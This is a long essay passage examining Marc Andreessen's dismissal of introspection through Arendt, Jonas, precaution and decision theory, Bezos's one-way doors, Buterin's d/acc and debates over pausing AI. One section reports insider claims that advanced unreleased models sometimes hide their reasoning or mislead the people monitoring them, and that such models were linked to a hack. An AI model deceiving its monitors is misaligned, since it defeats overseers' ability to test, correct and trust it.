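Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political philosopher who fled the Nazis, thought that people who are not especially wicked can do terrible things because they do not think. She began *The Human Condition* (1958) with the first artificial satellite, launched the year before. She feared that people could now do things they could no longer understand or talk about. If know-how and thought separated for good, people would be "at the mercy of every gadget which is technically possible". She argued that science could not settle whether to use a new power, because that was a political question, and she did not want to leave it to professional scientists or politicians. She proposed "to think what we are doing".

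Arendt developed the idea after attending the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she asked why a few Germans refused to take part in public life under the Nazis when most respectable people went along. She answered that the few had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves if they took part. Their moral rules were no better than those of their neighbours, who swapped theirs for new ones almost overnight. Arendt thought that people can ask this question only if they are used to the silent conversation with oneself that she called thinking, which takes no great intelligence or education.

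Arendt's argument conflicts with "zero" introspection more directly than Clifford's does, because the conversation she describes is a kind of introspection. Futrelle uses her argument to criticize Shield AI, a drone company that a16z has backed. He quotes its chief executive as saying, "We literally spend no time talking about the politics of particular missions." The remark is about what people at the company discuss, and they may still think about the politics privately. Arendt was also explaining how ordinary people came to support mass murder, so applying her argument to a drone company takes some care, and applying it to a photo-sharing app takes more.

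Futrelle also argues from neuroscience, saying that people use the same parts of the brain to examine themselves and to understand others, so those who give up introspection become worse at imagining what other people feel. The overlap does not prove this, because people could stop using one ability without losing the other, even if both depend on the same parts of the brain.

Martin Heidegger is a harder case for Arendt. Her former teacher was one of the deepest thinkers of the century, yet he joined the Nazi Party in 1933. In *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, Formosa answers with Arendt's own distinction between critical thinkers and "professional thinkers". Critical thinkers, such as Socrates, treat their conclusions as provisional until other people have tested them, while professional thinkers, such as Heidegger, trust themselves to settle a question alone. Formosa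 argues that only critical thinking makes people less likely to support evil. If he is right, a founder who reflects only in private may just become more confident in his mistakes.

Formosa also thinks Arendt generalised too much from Socrates, who would rather have died than be at odds with himself. Most people will put up with some self-disapproval for money or power, and many can talk themselves out of it. A conscience of Arendt's kind also gives little positive guidance, because it only forbids. In a later lecture, *Thinking and Moral Considerations*, Arendt accepted that thinking produces no final code of conduct. Thinking might stop an engineer from building a weapon, but it would give her no way to compare the people a medicine might harm with those who would die waiting for it.

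Berkowitz writes in *Our Concern With Ourselves* that conscience, in Arendt's account, paralyses people. Arendt valued this in emergencies, when everyone else was rushing along without thinking. Andreessen partly agrees with her about what reflection does, since he also says that it makes people stop. But he disagrees about when people need it, as he is talking about founders, for whom he thinks stopping is usually a mistake.

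Arendt accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse for taking no responsibility for the world, but the head of a large company does not have that excuse. She also argued that no leader achieves anything without help, so we should ask adults who followed a leader why they supported him, not why they obeyed. We can ask the same question of investors, who support companies without running them.

### Jonas and duties to the future

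Hans Jonas, another German-Jewish philosopher and a friend of Arendt, argued that new powers create new duties. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he observed that older moral theories dealt mostly with people living near each other at the same time. This made sense when people could do little to affect anyone far away or in the future. An ancient Greek fisherman could not empty the sea, but modern industry can, and it can also change the climate for people not yet born. Jonas thought that responsibility must reach as far as power does, so he proposed that people act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

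Because nobody can be sure of effects so far away, Jonas added a rule for uncertainty. When the stakes are this high and forecasts conflict, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. He had three main reasons:

- Evolution works in small steps and can survive its mistakes, but technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction.
- Once a technology is established, it gathers momentum and becomes hard to stop.
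- Humanity is the source of everything people value, so no possible gain could make up for losing it.

The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's conclusion that nobody may ever make humanity's existence or essence "a stake in the hazards of action". He thought a gamble on that scale might be acceptable to escape a disaster, but never merely to make life better.

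Jonas also wanted people to use fear as a guide, because they often learn what they value only by imagining its loss. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that when Jonas said people "ought" to fear for future generations, he meant more than that such fear would be fitting or useful. Andreessen, by contrast, distrusts public fear.

Many scholars regard Jonas's book as a foundation of the Precautionary Principle. The best-known objection to strong versions of that principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005), much as Deutsch does, that such versions forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose scientists alter rice to supply vitamin A. Growing the rice might damage other plants, but refusing to grow it might leave some children blind. A rule against doing anything that might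 cause serious harm forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks the rule seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Jonas has a partial answer, because his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, and the rice is not one. The objection still applies when both options might threaten humanity. Research on dangerous viruses might cause a terrible pandemic, or it might produce the vaccine that stops one. Jonas's preference for the bad forecast does not help here, because there is a bad forecast both for doing the research and for forgoing it.

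Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried to rescue the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends a rule called *maximin*, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls, and adds a fourth:

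- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that they cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Suppose a cautious policy will produce a benefit of between 10 and 12, while a bold one will produce anything from a loss of 1,000 to a benefit of 15. If nobody knows the odds, the cautious policy is the maximin choice. Choosing it gives up at most 5, so the second condition holds. If the bold policy could produce a benefit of 5,000, people might care a great deal about the difference, and Gardiner's principle would no longer require caution.

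Gardiner's version avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes in many cases, because it ignores far-fetched dangers and applies only when all the conditions hold. Sunstein also accepts extra precaution against catastrophes. But Andreessen could reject the second condition, because the growth he hopes for is enormous and nobody who wants it would consider giving it up a small sacrifice. Gardiner's principle provides no way to decide how much such gains are worth when nobody knows the chance of ruin. It also rarely applies to ordinary products, since few of them threaten ruin.

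### Virtue and excellence

Like Andreessen's side, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argues that people cannot see far enough ahead to write rules for all the situations new technologies will create. Deutsch would prepare for the unknown with general knowledge, but in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) Vallor argues that people also need good character. She thinks honest, brave and humble people will handle an unforeseen situation better than people who rely on a rulebook that doesn't cover it. In her view, people also need practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. Vallor draws on Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism to describe how people develop these qualities, and she recommends reflective self-examination as one way to do so.

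Some philosophers doubt that character is reliable enough for this purpose. They often cite a 1973 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in a great hurry. The situation seemed to affect them more than their values did. A defender of Vallor can reply that wise people know this about themselves and avoid getting into such a hurry. A company, for example, might wait until its safety tests are finished before setting a launch date.

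Andreessen also appeals to virtue, writing in the manifesto that he believes in "eudaimonia through arete", which he translates as flourishing through excellence. The phrase recalls Aristotle, whose ethics supports Andreessen in one respect, since Aristotle taught that people become brave by doing brave things, not by contemplating bravery. But Aristotle also thought that excellence of character requires practical wisdom, which includes deliberating well about what makes a whole life good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he advises people to notice which errors they are prone to, which they can hardly do without examining themselves, and to pull themselves in the opposite direction.

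Andreessen may mean excellence in an older sense, the strength and daring of Homer's warriors, which requires less self-knowledge. That would fit his praise of ambition and aggression. But he also praises pride and self-respect "when earned", and a person who never looks back at what he has done cannot know whether he has earned them.

### The exchange with Leo XIV

Andreessen had a brief public encounter with the idea of moral reflection four months before the Senra interview. On 7 November 2025, the Vatican released the *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the "Builders AI Forum 2025"* (2025), which Pope Leo XIV had sent to a conference in Rome. Leo described innovation as a possible way of taking part in God's creation and reasoned that it therefore carries moral weight, "for every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". He asked AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment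 as a fundamental part of their work".

In Catholic teaching, discernment means carefully judging what is right in a particular situation, and it usually includes examining one's own motives. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, wrote a method for it in the sixteenth century, which contradicts Andreessen's claim that nobody was introspective 400 years ago. People who do not believe in God can reject Leo's first premise and still accept the point about design. For example, an app that starts the next video automatically treats the user's attention as something to capture.

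Leo posted part of the message on X, and Andreessen reposted it with a picture from a widely shared interview with the actress Sydney Sweeney. Clarence-Smith's *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid...* describes the picture as showing the interviewer raising her eyebrows. Andreessen deleted the post after many users objected. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) reports that some critics were Christians who disliked seeing anyone mock the pope, while others attacked Andreessen's investments. Several people defended him, including a partner at a rival investment firm. The picture suggests he found the request ridiculous, but he gave no argument, so it is hard to tell which part of it he rejected.

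Leo returned to the subject in his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. He presented it, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'*, report that he asked AI developers and the politicians who regulate them to slow down and reflect on what they are doing. He wrote that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", and called for strong laws and independent oversight. He added that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". In his speech at the presentation, Leo XIV (2026) compared AI with nuclear weapons and said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control".

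The demand for public control addresses a weakness in the earlier message: builders can examine their consciences sincerely and still reach conclusions that suit them, as Clifford's shipowner did. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the same event and welcomed this kind of outside criticism. Winfield and colleagues report that he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

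### Criticism from defenders of capitalism

The manifesto's critics include supporters of capitalism as well as Futrelle, who writes for a left-wing magazine, and Leo, who wants more regulation. The Ayn Rand Institute promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended self-interest and wanted almost no government control of business. On an institute podcast, New Ideal (2023), Ben Bayer and Don Watkins praised the manifesto's support for technological progress but said that it lacked a moral foundation. They complained that Andreessen bases his case for progress on altruism, when a successful case would have to defend self-interest. Andreessen does stress how much other people gain from inventors' work, whereas followers of Rand believe that inventors have a right to pursue their own happiness whether or not others benefit.

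In May 2026, the Ayn Rand Institute (2026) recorded an episode about Andreessen's rejection of introspection. Onkar Ghate and Tristan de Liège discussed how introspection relates to success and moral responsibility, and how earned guilt differs from unearned guilt. Rand thought that people should regularly ask what they feel and why, since they may have absorbed their emotions from others without checking whether the ideas behind them are true. She considered unearned guilt one of the main weapons critics use against productive people.

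Rand would probably have shared some of Andreessen's anger at the "guilt-based whammy", but she offered a different remedy. In her view, a businessman who feels guilty has to examine himself to find out why. If he feels guilty about making a profit, he has done nothing wrong and should stop feeling guilty, but if he cheated a customer, he should put it right.

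## The case for deliberating most where mistakes cannot be undone

Rand's businessman can put things right by repaying the customer he cheated, but he could do nothing for a customer who had died. Because of this difference, some people who share Andreessen's hopes for technology think builders should act quickly when they could easily undo a mistake and deliberate longer when they could not. An *irreversible decision* is one whose effects are impossible or very hard to undo.

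### Bezos's doors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave the rule its best-known form in his letter to shareholders for 2015, in a passage that FS's *Brain Food* (2024) quotes. He called decisions that cannot be reversed "one-way doors" and said people should make them slowly, after consulting others. He considered most decisions reversible "two-way doors", and wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to make those quickly.

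According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Amazon failed with two services, Auctions and zShops, before its marketplace for outside sellers succeeded. The failures cost money, but they did not prevent a third attempt. Bezos thought large companies usually err by treating every decision as irreversible, which makes them slow and afraid to experiment. He added in a footnote that companies with the opposite habit, treating irreversible decisions as reversible, die out before they grow large. Anyone who studies only successful companies will therefore see too few of the reckless ones.

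In his next letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos advised making most decisions with about 70 percent of the information one would like to have, because he thought people who wait for 90 percent are usually too slow. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since nobody can measure what share of the desired information they have. The advice applies only if the company is good at noticing and correcting its bad decisions, which requires people who look back at them. Bezos contrasted a junior manager who defends a bad result by saying he followed the process with an experienced one who investigates what went wrong.

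Bezos used "two-way door" to mean a decision the company could reverse. He once doubted that a proposed Amazon television series would be any good but let the team make it, and the worst likely result was wasted money. Selling a faulty heater is also a two-way door for the company, which can recall it within a week, but the recall doesn't undo the loss for a family whose house has already burned down.

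### What it is worth to find out first

Decision theorists have a way to calculate when deliberation is worth its cost. The *value of information* is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing now. Let a stand for an act, s for the facts, and U(a, s) for how well the act turns out if those are the facts. Then:

Value of information = E[max over a of U(a, s)] − max over a of E[U(a, s)]

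E means the probability-weighted average over everything that might be true. The term before the minus sign covers the case where a person learns the facts and then picks the best act for them, and the term after it covers the case where he has to pick without knowing them. He should learn the facts first if the difference between the two terms is larger than the loss from delaying.

Suppose a company's new product has a 0.9 probability of being harmless, in which case launching it gains 100, and a 0.1 probability of being harmful, in which case launching it loses 1,000. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average, and not launching is worth 0, so without more information the company should not launch. If a study could reveal whether the product is harmless, the company would launch only if it was, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average. The study is therefore worth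 90, so the company should do it even if the delay costs 20.

Now suppose the company could withdraw a harmful product after losing only 20. Launching now would be worth 90 − 2 = 88. The study would add 2, which is too little to justify the same delay.

| | Loss of 1,000, no way back | Withdrawal after losing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | −10 | 88 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, ignoring the delay | 90 | 90 |
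| Study first, minus 20 for the delay | 70 | 70 |
| Value of the information | 90 | 2 |

The company does not need an exact probability of harm to reason this way. With 1,000 at stake, launching without a study beats not launching only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 11. Even an irreversible loss does not always justify a delay. If the chance of harm were 1 in 100, launching now would be worth 89 and the study would add 10, half of what the company would lose by delaying.

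Real studies miss some harmful products. Suppose this one never flags a harmless product but catches only 80 percent of harmful ones. Its value falls from 90 to 70, because the company will sometimes launch a harmful product after a clean result. If the study catches fewer than 30 percent, it is not worth a delay of 20. If it catches fewer than 10 percent, it is worth nothing, because the company should not launch even after a clean result.

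The decision also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a harmful product causes losses of 980 for outsiders and 20 for the company. If the company counts only its own losses, its case matches the right-hand column of the table and it will launch at once, even though everyone's losses together match the left-hand column, where the study is worth doing. The company can therefore skip research that the public needs without making any error in its calculations.

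In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that free information never lowers expected utility. Whatever a person learns, she can still do what she would have done without it, and she will change her mind only if another act now looks better. On average she therefore does at least as well as she would have without the information, and she does better if any possible finding would change her choice.

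Good's theorem covers only information that is free and changes nothing else. A study takes money and months in which people go without the product. It may also produce evidence that someone later uses to sue the company, which gives the company a selfish reason not to find out. Good also assumed that people judge their prospects by sound probabilities, but Hirschman's planners underestimate their own inventiveness, so news of a difficulty can lead them to give up a project they would have finished.

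### Keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this kind of reasoning to land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a planner can flood a valley for a reservoir this year or next. If she floods it now and botanists then discover that a rare plant grew there, she cannot bring the plant back. If she waits, she can still flood the valley next year. Waiting therefore has value because it lets her use what she learns in the meantime, and she will miss that value if she compares only the average costs and benefits of flooding. Economists call it *quasi-option value*, and it exists even if the planner is not averse to risk.

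A decision can be profitable but premature. If the irreversible loss in the new-product example is 500 instead of 1,000, launching now is worth 90 − 50 = 40, so a company choosing only between launching now and never launching would launch. But studying the product first is worth 70, even after subtracting the cost of the delay.

Waiting helps only if the facts become clearer, and it can also do irreversible damage, as when a patient dies before a drug becomes available. Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the planner could learn more without developing the land, but Wildavsky thought people often have to use a technology to find out what it does.

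A small launch may then be better than either waiting or a full launch. With the original loss of 1,000, suppose the company first tries the product on 1 percent of its customers and quickly learns whether it is harmful. The loss from a harmful product is now only 10, so the plan is worth 90 − 1 = 89, well above the 70 for a study with its delay. This is a good argument for Wildavsky's small trials, but they do not suit every danger. A cancer that takes twenty years to develop would not show up in time, and a contagious virus would spread beyond the volunteers.

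### Choosing which technology comes first

A company can delay its own launch, but somebody else may invent the same thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore focused on the order in which technologies arrive. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, he proposed *differential technological development*, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology can provide. Refusing to build something dangerous would then only postpone it, but the delay could still matter, because the world is much safer if the vaccine comes before the ability to make the virus.

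Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen. He shares much of the manifesto's enthusiasm. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the two world wars look like brief dips on the chart, and he thinks even a decade of delay would be extremely harmful. He also agrees that a new version of a technology often fixes a problem the old one caused, but he does not think this happens by itself. The ozone layer is recovering, for instance, because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to protect it.

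People can repair mistakes this way only if some of them survive. Buterin makes an exception for artificial intelligence because a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, might leave nobody alive to build the next version if it turned against people. He also fears that AI could help a dictatorship watch its citizens so closely that they could never overthrow it. Neither mistake could be undone, even though people would survive the second.

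Buterin called his programme *d/acc*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and differential. He wants builders to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters, quickly developed vaccines and secure software. He also wants them to avoid putting a small group in charge. He admits that some technologies are hard to classify. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) praised the essay for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. Defence can also be hard to sell. A café owner who filters the air protects all her customers, but few will pay extra for coffee to get cleaner air.

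The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, speeding up defences will not be enough, and somebody must also slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposed legal liability for people who use, supply or develop an AI that does damage, and perhaps for the owners of equipment it takes over.

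If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every chip, so no government could easily exempt its own army. The scheme resembles Arrow and Fisher's unflooded valley because it would preserve a choice that might otherwise disappear, and it would barely affect developers until somebody used it. But Buterin calls both liability and the permit scheme temporary, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

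Another way to allow speed is to reduce the damage a mistake can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to rely on many defences, and they call resilience the most neglected of them. In the worked example, resilience would shrink the loss from 1,000 towards 20, and companies could then act fast without risking such a large loss. Wildavsky also favoured resilience, but he hoped much of it would come from wealth and experience, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want people to reform their institutions deliberately.

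They accept that slowing down can provide more time, but object to treating the preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They also want to reduce the losses that caution causes. They would look for quicker ways to test new medicines if AI finds them faster than doctors can test them. In the numerical example, quicker tests would reduce the loss of 20 from delay, so more studies would be worth doing.

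Whether resilience is enough depends on the worst that AI could do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of these writers compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the habit of treating it as something like a separate species. People recovered from electrical fires and improved the wiring. But if AI killed everyone, as Buterin thinks it might, nobody would be left to recover, so that outcome would have to be prevented.

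### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, employees at two leading AI companies were arguing over a decision of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources' accounts do not establish how many employees held each view.

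The debate is partly about what the companies could reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off public access, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can never recall all the copies. Even switching off access would not undo a break-in the model had already helped somebody commit.

A model used only inside a company can still cause harm, although internal use seems easier to reverse because fewer people would depend on the model. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety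 requirements that could slow its releases.

The companies may also struggle to learn much by waiting. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead the people monitoring them about it. If a model can fool a test, a clean result means little, and a few more months of the same tests may not be worth the delay. But if the possible loss is large, the calculation still favours holding the model back until researchers have better tests.

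Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though he still expected progress to seem fast. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train and test their models. If he is right, the worked example undervalues delay, since a company can use the time to repair a product as well as to study it. If engineers could repair half of the harmful products, the plan to study first would be worth 95 instead of 90.

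### Mistakes about what is reversible

Bezos's rule fails when someone mistakes an irreversible decision for a reversible one. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads spread across northern Australia, poisoning predators, and nobody has found a way to get rid of them. Jonas warned that a decision can also become irreversible slowly, as people and businesses come to depend on a technology.

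A defender of the rule can treat reversibility as one more uncertain fact. The company that expects to withdraw a harmful product after losing 20 might find that the withdrawal fails, leaving it with the full loss of 1,000. The study was a waste when the withdrawal was certain to work, but it is worth the delay once the chance of failure exceeds about 18 percent. The company can also rehearse a recall before the launch to find out whether it works.

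These precautions do not help with a danger nobody has imagined. They also depend on honest estimates from people who want to launch. Those people may persuade themselves that the recall will work, much as Clifford's shipowner persuaded himself that his ship was sound.

### Rivals who will not wait

Delay achieves less if a rival launches the same product anyway. The public still suffers the harm, and the careful company also loses sales. In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander used this kind of argument against a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Under SURA, people who believe their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and warn governments and the press.

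In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) writes that Alexander wanted to leave room for another plan, in which the more careful companies would build powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, with a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second choice.

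Buterin replied that the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because both tell the supposed good side to get there first. Several companies can each believe they are the careful one, and each will then give the others a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also objected that advancing AI's capabilities uses up the time left for making it safe, though he thought he and Alexander differed less in practice than it might seem.

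Alexander's plan makes sense only if the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, and if its progress does little to speed up the companies behind it. An agreement that binds everyone would avoid both problems but is hard to reach and keep. Buterin conceded in 2025 that slowing down is unstable, since whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead, although he counted the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far. For this reason, he designed his weekly permits to stop everyone's chips at once. The permits would still require rival governments to cooperate before the emergency.

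### Who gets to decide

Whoever judges which decisions are irreversible may profit from the answer. Andreessen made this complaint about AI companies that ask for regulation, and some of his critics share his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A pause that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic, however sincere Amodei was. Andreessen concludes from such conflicts of interest that governments should regulate less, whereas Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself.

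Giving the decision to governments would not remove the conflict. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. He also distrusts small boards, and criticised OpenAI's directors for trying to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 based on secret information they would not explain. In each of nine informal online polls he ran that year, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any one group monopolise it. The polls were small and reached mainly his followers, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants.

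Buterin's answer is to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the most drastic powers, and to rely on liability where possible. Liability spares officials from having to predict which products will do harm, because courts can wait for the evidence. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody can sue after a disaster that leaves no survivors. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters the largest irreversible mistakes least, so somebody still has to judge those in advance.

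## Does introspection make founders and investors worse at their work?

People usually draw on past mistakes to predict new ones, and Andreessen thinks they often learn the wrong lesson from them. This is his best argument against looking back, and it applies mainly to investors. He made it to Harry Stebbings about two weeks after the Senra interview.

### The scalded stove

In *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show, Andreessen accepts that people learn from mistakes but says this sometimes harms them. He describes the investor with a "scalded stove", who avoids a whole field after one loss and believes he is being responsible. His examples of such fields are internet search, where he says the companies of the 1990s did badly, and artificial intelligence, which he says was a very good way to lose money between 1945 and 2017.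 When he was a student in the late 1980s, AI was "the one field that you knew would never succeed". He says founders make the same mistake and may stay angry for life at the kind of business they failed in. He thinks this seldom hurts them, because most go on to do something else.

Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, had described this error in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They also explained why experience does not correct it. An investor who overrates a field keeps investing and finds out that he was wrong, but one who underrates it stays away and gets no new results that could change his mind.

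An investor who gives up on a field after one failure is overreacting, but he should not ignore a long run of failures. Suppose he thinks a field is equally likely to be promising, with one company in ten succeeding, or hopeless, with none succeeding. If he backs one company and it fails, the probability that the field is promising should drop only from 50 percent to 47 percent, because most companies fail even in a promising field. After ten failures in a row it should be 26 percent, and after twenty it should be 11 percent. He might still invest at 11 percent, because one success can pay for many failures, but he needs to have kept track of the failures to know the odds.

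Andreessen's argument is about how much to learn from a loss. When an old loss is making their partners emotional about a new deal, he and Horowitz point this out and tell them to let it go. He limits the argument to venture capital. Bond investors can't make up for their losses with one huge success, so his advice to them is "better learn from your mistakes".

Internet search is a weaker example than it seems. Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia, the two venture firms that backed Google in 1999, had already done well from Excite and Yahoo, which helped people find things on the early web. That experience may have helped them. Andreessen also chose two fields that eventually made investors rich. People who lost money in a field that never recovered were right to avoid it afterwards, but people rarely tell stories about them.

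Andreessen himself learns from the companies he missed. His firm declined to invest in Anduril's first large funding round because it feared the politics of weapons. He told Stebbings that he very much regrets this and would not make the same mistake again. He has also concluded that his firm was wrong every time it turned down a promising young company over the price. Another firm, Bessemer Venture Partners, publishes a list of successful companies it turned down, including Apple and Google. Investors are likely to become too timid if they review only their losses and too bold if they review only their missed chances, so it is better to review both.

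### Introspection before Freud

Some very well-known men of earlier times examined themselves, although Andreessen told Senra that the great men of the past did not. Around the year 400, the North African bishop Augustine devoted several pages of his *Confessions* to asking why he had stolen pears as a boy when he had better ones at home. He decided that he had enjoyed doing wrong, and that he would not have done it alone.

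While running a printing business, Benjamin Franklin kept a little book with a page for each of thirteen virtues, such as order and frugality. Every evening he put a black mark beside each virtue he had failed in that day. He wrote that he was surprised he had so many faults and pleased to see them diminish.

Andrew Carnegie is the best counterexample, because he was the kind of builder Andreessen had in mind. In December 1868, when he was 33 and making about $50,000 a year, he wrote a memorandum to himself in a New York hotel. He called the worship of money debasing and feared that many more years of it would "degrade me beyond hope of permanent recovery". He resolved to leave business at 35. Instead, he built the largest steel company in the world, sold it when he was 65, and gave most of the money away. Introspection evidently did not stop him from building the company, though the memorandum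 does not show that it made him better at producing steel, since he ignored its main conclusion for more than thirty years.

Futrelle adds that the temple at Delphi bore the words "Know thyself", and that the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu told commanders to know themselves as well as the enemy. Sun Tzu was at least writing for people of action, but he probably meant that they should know the condition of their armies more than their own feelings.

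Leslie agrees with Andreessen that prolonged, self-lacerating introspection is a cultural invention that began in Europe, but he traces it to Martin Luther instead of Freud. In his account, Protestants popularised the idea that people must search their inner selves relentlessly, whereas Augustine and other ancient writers did not think their inner lives were unique or fascinating in their own right. Leslie sees that this history is awkward for Andreessen, because capitalist enterprise grew up alongside Protestantism. If relentless self-scrutiny made people bad at business, the most self-scrutinising parts of Europe should have done worse than they did.

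Leslie also observes that many high achievers seem to do without self-reflection. He says that Paul McCartney is least interesting when talking about himself, and that Tony Blair told an interviewer he didn't spend much time psychoanalysing himself. Leslie thinks self-doubt conflicts with how fast entrepreneurs have to move, and that introspection harms anyone who needs to be absorbed in a task, such as an athlete during a match. The point about athletes is convincing, but a tennis player who shouldn't analyse her serve during a point can still study a recording of it the next day. The interviews are weaker evidence, because a politician has good reasons not to share his self-doubt with a journalist.

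### Reflection and rumination

Psychologists once measured self-attention with a single questionnaire about how much people noticed and thought about their own feelings and motives. Puzzlingly, high scorers knew themselves better than low scorers did but were also more distressed. Trapnell and Campbell (1999) argued in *Private self-consciousness and the five-factor model of personality* that the questionnaire combined two unrelated habits: reflection, which comes from curiosity, and rumination, which comes from worry. A founder might reflect on why she always hires people like herself, or ruminate by lying awake replaying an argument with an investor.

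Trapnell had developed the distinction in his doctoral dissertation, *Self-consciousness and the five factor model of personality* (1995), which reports eight studies. In one of them he compared people's descriptions of themselves with their dormitory roommates' judgements. Rumination was associated with neuroticism, and reflection with openness, or curiosity about ideas and experiences. Trapnell thought rumination probably accounted for the distress and reflection for the self-knowledge.

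Andreessen told Senra that introspection is probably linked to neuroticism. According to Trapnell, rumination is linked to neuroticism but reflection is not. A founder who gives up both to reduce distress also loses a source of self-knowledge.

Later research suggests that people may find it hard to reflect without also ruminating. *Self-rumination, self-reflection, and depression* (2009) found that reflection by itself was associated with less depression, but that people who reflected a lot also tended to ruminate, which cancelled the benefit. *The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale* separately measures how much people examine themselves and how clearly they understand themselves. People who examined themselves more were more anxious and stressed, though not more depressed, while those who understood themselves more clearly were less anxious, stressed and depressed. People who had kept diaries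 examined themselves more than others but understood themselves less clearly.

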